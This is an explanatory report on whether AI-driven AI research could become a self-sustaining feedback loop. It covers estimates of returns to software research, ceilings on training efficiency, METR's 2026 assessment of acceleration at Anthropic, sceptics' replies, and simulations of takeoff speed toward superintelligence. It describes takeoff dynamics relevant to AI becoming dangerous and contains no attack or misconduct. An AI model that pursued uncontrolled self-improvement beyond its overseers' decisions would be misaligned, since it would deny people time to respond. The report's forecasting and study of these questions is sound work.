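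The estimates of r for AI software are only a partial reply to his argument. Many are above one, which gives some support for an initial acceleration, but they are based on past research progress and can't show that r would stay above one through many more doublings. His argument is weaker against a short acceleration, which needs favourable returns for only a few doublings and could still compress several years of progress into one year.

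In 2026 Lambert argued that friction makes self-improvement lossy, meaning that some of AI's gains don't turn into further progress. How much this matters depends on whether the share lost grows. If a company always wastes half of its research effort, progress is slower but can still accelerate. If the share it wastes rises with the size of the AI workforce, for example because people have to check more output, useful research effort grows more slowly than efficiency, and an r just above one is no longer enough for progress to accelerate. A company could measure this by tracking what share of its models' research it uses as the models improve.

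### How far software could improve

Software can't improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI can do all AI research, training could still become between a million (10^6) and ten million billion (10^16) times as efficient.

Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs an estimated 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to replace human researchers would take about 10^28. If the two were equally capable, the brain would learn 10,000 times as efficiently. Because both figures are uncertain, they put the gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

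They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible learning, and list several possible gains.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of the same size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Spending more of the learning on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
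| Combining and extending the traits of the ablest people | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between minds | 3- to 10-fold |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

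The largest entry shows how speculative the list is. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each of its parameters. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, but takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if each second of sight and sound counts as one. By this standard, it gets about two million times too little data. If each second counted as a thousand pieces, the shortfall would be 2,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may also follow a different rule.

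Davidson and Houlden use the 16 orders of magnitude to mean that the same computing power could produce an AI as capable as one from a training run up to 10^16 times as large with the original methods. This assumes that larger runs would keep bringing gains at a scale no one has come near. They also don't mean that a company could train a human-level AI with 10^16 times less computing power. By comparison, the 700-fold saving on matching GPT-2 since 2019 is just under three orders of magnitude.

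The estimate has better support up to the efficiency of human learning than beyond it, because the brain already learns that efficiently, if the figure for its computing is about right. There is no comparable example for the next 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the upper limit a massive uncertainty and admit to a fair amount of guesswork.

### What a ceiling changes

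A distant ceiling has little effect on how an acceleration begins. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. The table applies this rule to the earlier example, with r starting at 2, a λ of one and a first doubling that takes three months.

| Highest possible gain in efficiency | First five doublings | First ten doublings | Gain when progress stops accelerating |
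|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 8.9 months | 18 months | about 30-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 trillion-fold | 8.5 months | 10.3 months | about 1 million-fold |
| No ceiling | 8.4 months | 10 months | never |

The lowest ceiling delays the first five doublings by only about two weeks. The ceiling's height matters far more for how long the acceleration lasts and how much software improves in total. Progress stops accelerating well before the ceiling, when r falls to one. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, this happens after software has improved only about 70-fold. Most of the possible improvement would then come while progress was slowing down.

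A ceiling could prevent an acceleration if developers used up much of the available improvement before AI took over the research. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by lowering their estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2, based on the progress they expect by 2030. Returns could also decline faster or slower than they assume. Returns might fall sharply while software was still far from the ceiling if the remaining improvements needed enormous experiments, or they might hold steady until software was within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

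A high ceiling offers little protection. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky calls the view that a limit makes AI safe the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy, and points out that a supernova is not infinitely hot either. A ceiling helps only if it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and the estimate of its distance doesn't show whether it is.

The uncertainty about human learning may narrow first, because once AI can do all of a researcher's work, developers can compare the computing power used to train it with the estimate for the brain. The decline in r will be harder to detect. If r starts at 1.7 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r should fall by about 0.17 with each tenfold gain in efficiency. The published ranges for r are far wider than that, so present data could not reveal such a decline. And if returns stay steady until software is almost at its limit, measurements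 of r will give hardly any warning that the ceiling is near.

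## How strong the feedback loop is in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic's models seemed to be improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping to build them. This speed-up may not sustain itself. Suppose that extra staff and chips make AI one per cent more capable, and that the better AI then finds improvements that add another half a per cent. If each further gain is half the size of the one before, the total approaches two per cent. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, but the pace stays doubled only while the company's staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate. If each gain instead led to a larger one, progress would keep speeding up even without more staff or chips.

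The loop in this example has a strength of 0.5, because each gain leads to a further gain half as large. A loop of strength s below one eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s), so a strength of 0.2 raises the pace by a quarter and a strength of 0.8 makes it five times as fast. If s is one or more, the speedup has no such limit. As described earlier, s is the product of r, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

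### Fifteen per cent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help for the loop to reach a strength of one. They set r at 1, near the low end of the published estimates, and measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Gaining 15 ECI points takes about ten times the effective compute, so gaining one point takes about 1.17 times as much. If better algorithms supply all of that increase, cumulative research effort has to grow by the same factor when r is 1. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by about 17%.

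In terms of elasticities, the condition is 1 × 6.5 × (response of research effort) > 1, so the response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues express this as 15 per cent more research effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to 4.8 would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

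To see how close AI comes to this, they looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about nine per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

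Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own work, which is only one input to research. The last column of the table shows how much this matters if people account for a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution between people and compute is one.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength if all research speeds up | Loop strength if only people's third speeds up |
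|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.01 | 0.34 |

A different r would change every figure in proportion. With the r of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill reported for language models, the threshold falls to about eight per cent per point, and the fourfold gain would be just enough if it applied to all research. With an r of 0.8, the threshold rises to 19 per cent.

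The nine per cent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. No one has measured how the effect changed over the 16 points, but if it had risen in a straight line from zero, it would have reached about 17 per cent by the last one, which is above the threshold.

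They also suggest estimating the response from what companies spend. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. The response of research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. A company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI for the response to reach 15 per cent. If it spends a tenth, the response is only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Companies don't publish this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with wages and experiments, but OpenAI's report of a 100-fold rise in six months suggests that it is changing quickly.

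In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They describe several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How much of the research AI does

The fourfold figure comes from an Anthropic survey in March 2026. According to The Decoder, 130 employees estimated how much Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, raised their output, and the median estimate was a factor of four. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

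Anthropic's other figures measure how much code is written. Its leaders estimate that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the company's code, including scripts and experiments. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers produced eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks the code figure implies a large productivity gain. If each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than double productivity in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, eight times as much code doubles output. The result depends heavily on code quality, and AI can easily write long programs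 that nobody needs. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under one per cent in February, although it used its own models to rate who led the work. The models' judgement seems to be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

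Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects, but they tested different people using older models. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source programmers slower. In an update on its second trial, METR (2026) reported an effect within a few per cent of zero for 47 newly recruited developers, with an interval that included both speed-ups and slowdowns. METR thinks late-2025 AI probably did make developers faster. The developers and tasks that AI helped most tended to drop out of the experiment, so the true effect could be much larger than the trial measured.

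Surveys avoid that problem. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, but METR (2026) warns that people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

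### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and to interview about 15 staff. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the amount of computing used for training. METR is a non-profit and takes no payment for such work. AI companies do give it access to their models, though, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

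METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, bases its main measurement on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

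METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better software would have had to account for all of it. Suppose, using round figures for the industry rather than Anthropic's own, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to triple, so that effective compute grew about 13.5-fold. If each doubling of effective compute raises index scores by the same amount, progress 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow about 140-fold a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold a year instead of threefold. This calculation may overstate the gain in efficiency, since training aimed at the kinds of task in the index could raise scores without improving the algorithms as much.

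METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, this means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The public cannot check the figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. According to Rodriguez's summary of one part of the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

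The timing does not fit this explanation well. Anthropic's scores began to climb faster around October 2025, but the company rated Claude as leading less than one per cent of its research as late as February 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. AI can also speed up research that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helped mainly in this way, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

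In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. If the answers were accurate and applied to all research, the loop would be self-sustaining as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5, because a doubling over 4.5 points is 15 per cent per point. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little thought, and someone who finishes their own tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

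METR saw no sign that a shortage of good ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding is also weaker evidence against diminishing returns than it may seem, because each improvement could be getting harder to find while the company added enough AI labour to make up for it. An outsider would see no bottleneck until the company could no longer add enough.

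### Replies to the assessment

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

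That analysis matters for Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had met the threshold, but METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. In stock market listing documents published the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

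Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR had reasoned that, given diminishing returns and a heavy dependence on computing power, a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast.

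Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, thinks now is the time to prepare for recursive self-improvement. Preparing would make sense even if the loop is not yet self-sustaining, because a doubled pace already halves the time to respond to each new level of capability.

### The case that the loop is much too weak

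Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 0.56 calculated by Cunningham and colleagues. A few changes to their assumptions would give a result close to Naam's. If the fourfold gain applies only to the third of research effort that people contribute, the strength falls to 0.19. If the gain is also twofold instead of fourfold, it falls to 0.09. Their spending method gives 0.1 to 0.2 if companies spend a tenth of their research budgets on running AI.

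One objection to Naam's estimate is that whether a chart of AI capability against computing power flattens or curves upwards depends on the scale used to measure capability. Neither shape shows how strong the feedback loop is, because the chart doesn't measure how much research an extra point of capability makes possible. If a modest rise in the score makes AI much more useful to researchers, an estimate based only on a flattening curve will be too low.

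The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas base their doubts on the rising cost of each unit of AI progress. A loop can sustain itself despite rising costs, just as progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find. But it matters where the extra AI labour comes from. A company can get more of it by making its AI more efficient or by giving its AI more chips, and only the first is part of a loop that runs on software alone. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power that runs AI researchers. If spending on that computing power rises 100-fold and the pace of progress doubles, much of the speed-up may end when the company has no more chips to move from other uses.

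The record of publicly available models also gives the sceptics some support. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best ECI score has risen steadily since September 2024 by about 14 points a year, which is faster than before 2024. If the rate of progress across the industry had doubled in October 2025, the best score should have been well above that trend a year later. As thezvi acknowledges, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

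Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump at Mythos could be chance, or that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and caught up. A company that starts 14 points behind a frontier moving at 14 points a year would have to improve twice as fast for a year just to catch up. Todd also suggests an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models and may be about five times as large. Five times the effective compute adds about ten ECI points, or roughly nine months of progress at the public rate, but a company can't repeat such an increase every few months. METR's data are evidence against this explanation for Anthropic's acceleration as a whole, though not necessarily for the jump at Mythos.

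Time horizons don't conclusively show how strong the feedback loop is either. Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's tests, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The apparent acceleration in time horizons in early 2026 might therefore have been a statistical artefact.

### Why the estimates differ

METR's assessment and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues agree more closely than they seem to. A loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast, which is within METR's range. If AI caused all of the acceleration and the pace had settled at 1.9 times its old level, the loop's strength would be about 0.47. Even a threefold pace would require a strength of only 0.67. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop that falls well short of sustaining itself,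 and Anthropic could cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration without AI progress ever becoming self-sustaining.

Naam's figure is harder to reconcile with METR's. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast, just below METR's lower figure of 1.3. Both could still be right if Anthropic's acceleration is mostly a one-time gain. When AI first takes over a large part of the coding, research effort jumps and progress speeds up at once. If the next models add little to research effort, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

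They also rely on different models. METR's data include three models that Anthropic had not released, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. The estimated acceleration was about 1.7 times in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Unreleased models can't explain the whole gap between Anthropic's index and the public trend, because the estimate was already 1.7 without the newest of them. The rest could come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or from other companies speeding up less.

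METR acknowledges that its baseline, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace is 1.3 times its pace in those years, its present pace is only about 1.5 times normal. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on others. But METR also lists reasons why it could have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

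Focusing on tasks that are easy to check may not weaken the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy but don't feed back into AI research. A company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while its models became only slightly better at most jobs. But if research depends on judgement that no benchmark measures, as Naam and Lambert believe, scores on easily checked tasks overstate how much the models contribute to research.

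Some of the disagreement arises because the sources consider different periods. Anthropic's threshold is about the present pace, while the 15 per cent threshold is about whether the pace would keep rising now. Tadepalli's simulations, about half of which produced a lasting acceleration, are about the long run. A feedback loop can meet any one of these tests without meeting the others.

### Observations that would separate them

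The next few generations of models will provide some evidence of how strong the loop is. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the pace of progress should fall back if the gain was one-time, level off if the loop has a steady strength below one, and keep rising if the strength is above one. The present data are too imprecise to distinguish these cases, since the confidence interval for the current pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It would help if Anthropic and its rivals published scores for unreleased models soon after training them, along with the growth of their staff and research computing. The best public score should also rise well above its old trend once companies release the models that METR saw, unless Anthropic was mainly catching up.

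Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for more direct data, including data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A company could, for example, give similar research teams the same number of chips and randomly assign each team one of two models eight ECI points apart. It would then compare how much each team improved the company's software, rather than rely on researchers' own sense of their productivity.

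If r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if teams with the better model progress about 3.4 times as fast as the others. At nine per cent per point, they would progress twice as fast, and if Naam is right, only 13 to 28 per cent faster. Differences this large should be measurable even with a modest number of teams. The trial would have to last long enough for real experiments, because a test of coding alone would miss the delays and shortages that may keep the loop weak.

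## What diminishing returns do to the length of a takeoff

To turn r into calendar time, forecasters also have to estimate how fast research would be going when AI takes it over, how far software could still improve and how many chips companies would have by then.

### A simulation of fully automated research

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, published through Forethought, starts when AI can do all AI research. They define this as the point when the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

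They first estimate how much faster software would improve as a result. Duplicated work and the fixed supply of chips for experiments would keep the speed-up far below 900-fold. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. They also cite a survey in which five AI researchers guessed that AI progress as a whole would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and they convert the average guess of 5 into a factor of 10 for software alone. They choose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made many of the easy improvements.

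They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. This is faster than most estimates for algorithmic efficiency, because their definition of a doubling also counts gains in capability. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The simulation then calculates each later doubling from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

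Here p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its median is 0.3, so twice as many researchers make research 23 per cent faster. In the earlier example, there was no duplication of effort and no shortage of compute, so p was 1. With an r of 2, each doubling in that example took 29 per cent less time than the last. With a p of 0.3, each doubling takes only 10 per cent less time than the last at the same r, and about 3 per cent less at the median r of 1.2.

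Because r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its ceiling, it eventually drops below one. With median values, this happens after about 15 doublings, and each doubling after that takes longer than the last.

The last step converts doublings of software into years of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software and more computing power have each supplied half of recent progress. With the chips fixed, all progress has to come from software, so one year of AI progress takes two years' worth of software improvement, or eight doublings.

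Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation repeatedly, drawing each input from its range. At least three years of AI progress took place within one year in 57 per cent of runs, and within four months in 41 per cent. At least ten years of progress took place within one year in 18 per cent of runs, and within four months in 12 per cent. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between the model behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI finds a radically different way to make progress.

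Including the time needed to train new models barely changed the results, because the simulated company used some of its software gains to shorten training. In another version, AI gradually sped up research over five years before it could do all of the research itself. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent in this version, probably because it starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

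### What happens when one input is worse

The following table applies Forethought's equations with every input at its median except the one named.

| Input changed | AI progress in the first year | Time needed for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years | 7 months |
| Initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 | 1.1 years | 29 months |
| r of 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 2.1 years | 27 months |
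| r of 0.4 instead of 1.2 | 1 year | centuries |
| Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away instead of 11 | 3.4 years | 9 months |
| p of 0.15 instead of 0.3, with r unchanged | 4.3 years | 8 months |

A small initial speed-up and a low r reduce the first year's progress by about the same amount. If the initial speed-up is only twofold, everything takes four times as long, but progress still accelerates. If r is 0.4, doublings slow from 11 days for the first to nearly four months for the eighth, and three years of progress would require more chips.

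Duplication of effort makes little difference in the table because r is held fixed. When r is close to one, each doubling takes almost as long as the one before, so p hardly matters. In practice, a field with more duplication would also have a lower r, unless its ideas were easier to find.

The initial speed-up also largely explains the two main probabilities. If every doubling took the same time, fitting three years of progress into one would require a sixfold speed-up, and fitting ten years into one would require a 20-fold speed-up. Within Davidson and Houlden's range, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 20-fold. Adding uncertainty about r and the ceiling therefore barely changes either probability, because favourable values roughly offset unfavourable ones.

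It is therefore a serious weakness that the range for the speed-up relies on a few researchers' guesses about an AI workforce that no one has seen. The ceiling and several adjustments to r also depend on two authors' judgement. Running the simulation thousands of times shows what these guesses imply when combined but adds no evidence that they are right. Davidson and Houlden accept much of this criticism. They warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously and describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

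They also say that their main version underestimates the speed of progress if the company is still buying chips, and overestimates it if earlier AI has already used up many of the easy improvements or if people pause to check whether the new models are safe.

### An older model that includes chips and spending

Davidson had published a broader model two years earlier, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period ends roughly when a takeoff begins, as this report uses the term.

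His best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He based this partly on the differences between successive language models and partly on how intelligence varies with brain size. He then simulated how quickly better software, better chips and higher spending would close this gap.

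The gap took about 12 years to close without help from AI, and about five when AI automated a growing share of research and the wider economy. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and 80 per cent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

In this model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research doubled efficiency about 1.25 times. The figure for hardware was about five, close to the ratio for transistors per chip in Bloom and colleagues' data. The length of the period depended most on the compute needed to train AGI, followed by the size of the gap, the loss from working in parallel, and only then the returns to software research. When spending on chips is growing quickly, effective compute can rise a lot even if software research has poor returns.

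Davidson also expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. He thought the first doubling of software after AGI would take a month or less. For the period before AGI, he assumed software would double only every two and a half years until investment picked up, which now looks too slow. The median date for full automation in his simulations was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating his model with newer data moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

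### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025. Its model divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it comes to match the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, it no longer needs human researchers and continues to improve itself.

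Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, but the AI Futures Project expects better research taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. A company with limited chips eventually gains little from faster coding, whereas better taste lets it learn more from each experiment. Progress then accelerates only if AI's taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case, though it would take less time than the last in 38 per cent of the simulations.

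The company's supply of chips also grows in the model, so the median takeoff doesn't simply stall. If the software loop fades in a simulation, AI can still reach superintelligence later with more computing power. The project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as those people exceed the median professional.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year of automated coding, and a 60 per cent chance that it will arrive within three years. With his inputs, the model gave 26 and 43 per cent. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks companies with plenty of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need less computing.

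Diminishing returns can slow progress even before a takeoff begins. The group's earlier model wrongly implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. Correcting this error and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated made the expected date of a superhuman coder about two years later.

More recent evidence has moved the forecast dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the project added forecasts of coding automation based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The model now also accounts for the time it takes to train new models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

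The original model is hard to check because it has 33 inputs. METR (2026) built a simpler one with eight inputs and deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most simulations. Extremely powerful AI could therefore arrive within about a decade even without superhuman research taste, as long as computing power keeps growing.

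### What the forecasts measure

In a forecasting pilot that METR ran in 2025, experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. Both figures are far lower than Davidson and Houlden's 57 per cent, but the pilot's forecasts also had to allow for the chance that AI would not take over research by then. If a threefold acceleration required full automation, an expert who agreed with the 57 per cent and gave automation about a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2029 would still answer about 20 per cent.

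Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* covers a wider range of abilities, estimating the time from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields.

| Forecast | Starting point | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI does all AI research | Progress within one year, without more chips | 57% chance of at least three years' worth |
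| Davidson | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Time until it can automate all of them | Median 2.9 years; 80% interval 0.8 to 12.5 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | AI can replace a company's coders | Time until superintelligence | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Time until it surpasses geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under one year, 50% under four, 75% under ten |
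| METR's pilot | 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |

None of these forecasts measures the time from AGI to decisive capability. Davidson's period falls almost entirely before AGI. The AI Futures Project starts counting when AI can do all the coding, which may also be before AGI because such AI may still lack research taste. Forethought estimates the pace of progress, so calculating a duration also requires an estimate of how much progress decisive capability needs. At median values, three years of progress would take about seven months, but ten would take much longer because the feedback loop would already be weakening.

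### When a delay shortens the takeoff

Diminishing returns before AGI may shorten the takeoff that follows, a possibility Kokotajlo raises in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast. If AGI takes a long time to arrive, companies will have built up enormous computing power by then. The first methods that work will probably also use that power inefficiently, which leaves plenty of room for quick improvement.

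Suppose that ideas prove harder to find than expected and AGI arrives four years late, while a company's stock of chips triples every year. When AGI arrives, the company has 81 times as many chips as it would have had without the delay. If each AI researcher needs the same computing power in either case, the company can run 81 times as many of them and give them 81 times as much compute for experiments. With a λ of 0.6, research starts at 14 times the speed it would have had without the delay.

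Davidson's model shows the opposite case, in which early gains bring AGI sooner but make the takeoff longer. Suppose that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 calculations. If AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks at 10^30, it helps with research for a long time before AGI and brings the date forward, but effective compute still has to rise a millionfold from that point. If AI can't automate a fifth of tasks until 10^34, people have to do more of the work without its help and AGI comes later, but the remaining hundredfold increase happens quickly.

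That comparison covers progress up to AGI, but early gains could also slow progress after AGI by leaving fewer easy improvements for later systems.

The result in the four-year delay example depends on why AGI is late. If it is late because training it takes 81 times as much compute, the extra chips help less. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with 81 times the compute is nine times as large, so it takes about nine times as much compute to run. The company can then run only nine times as many AI researchers, and it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Research would start about 3.7 times as fast, instead of 14 times, if experiments were not a constraint, and the gain could be much smaller if they were.

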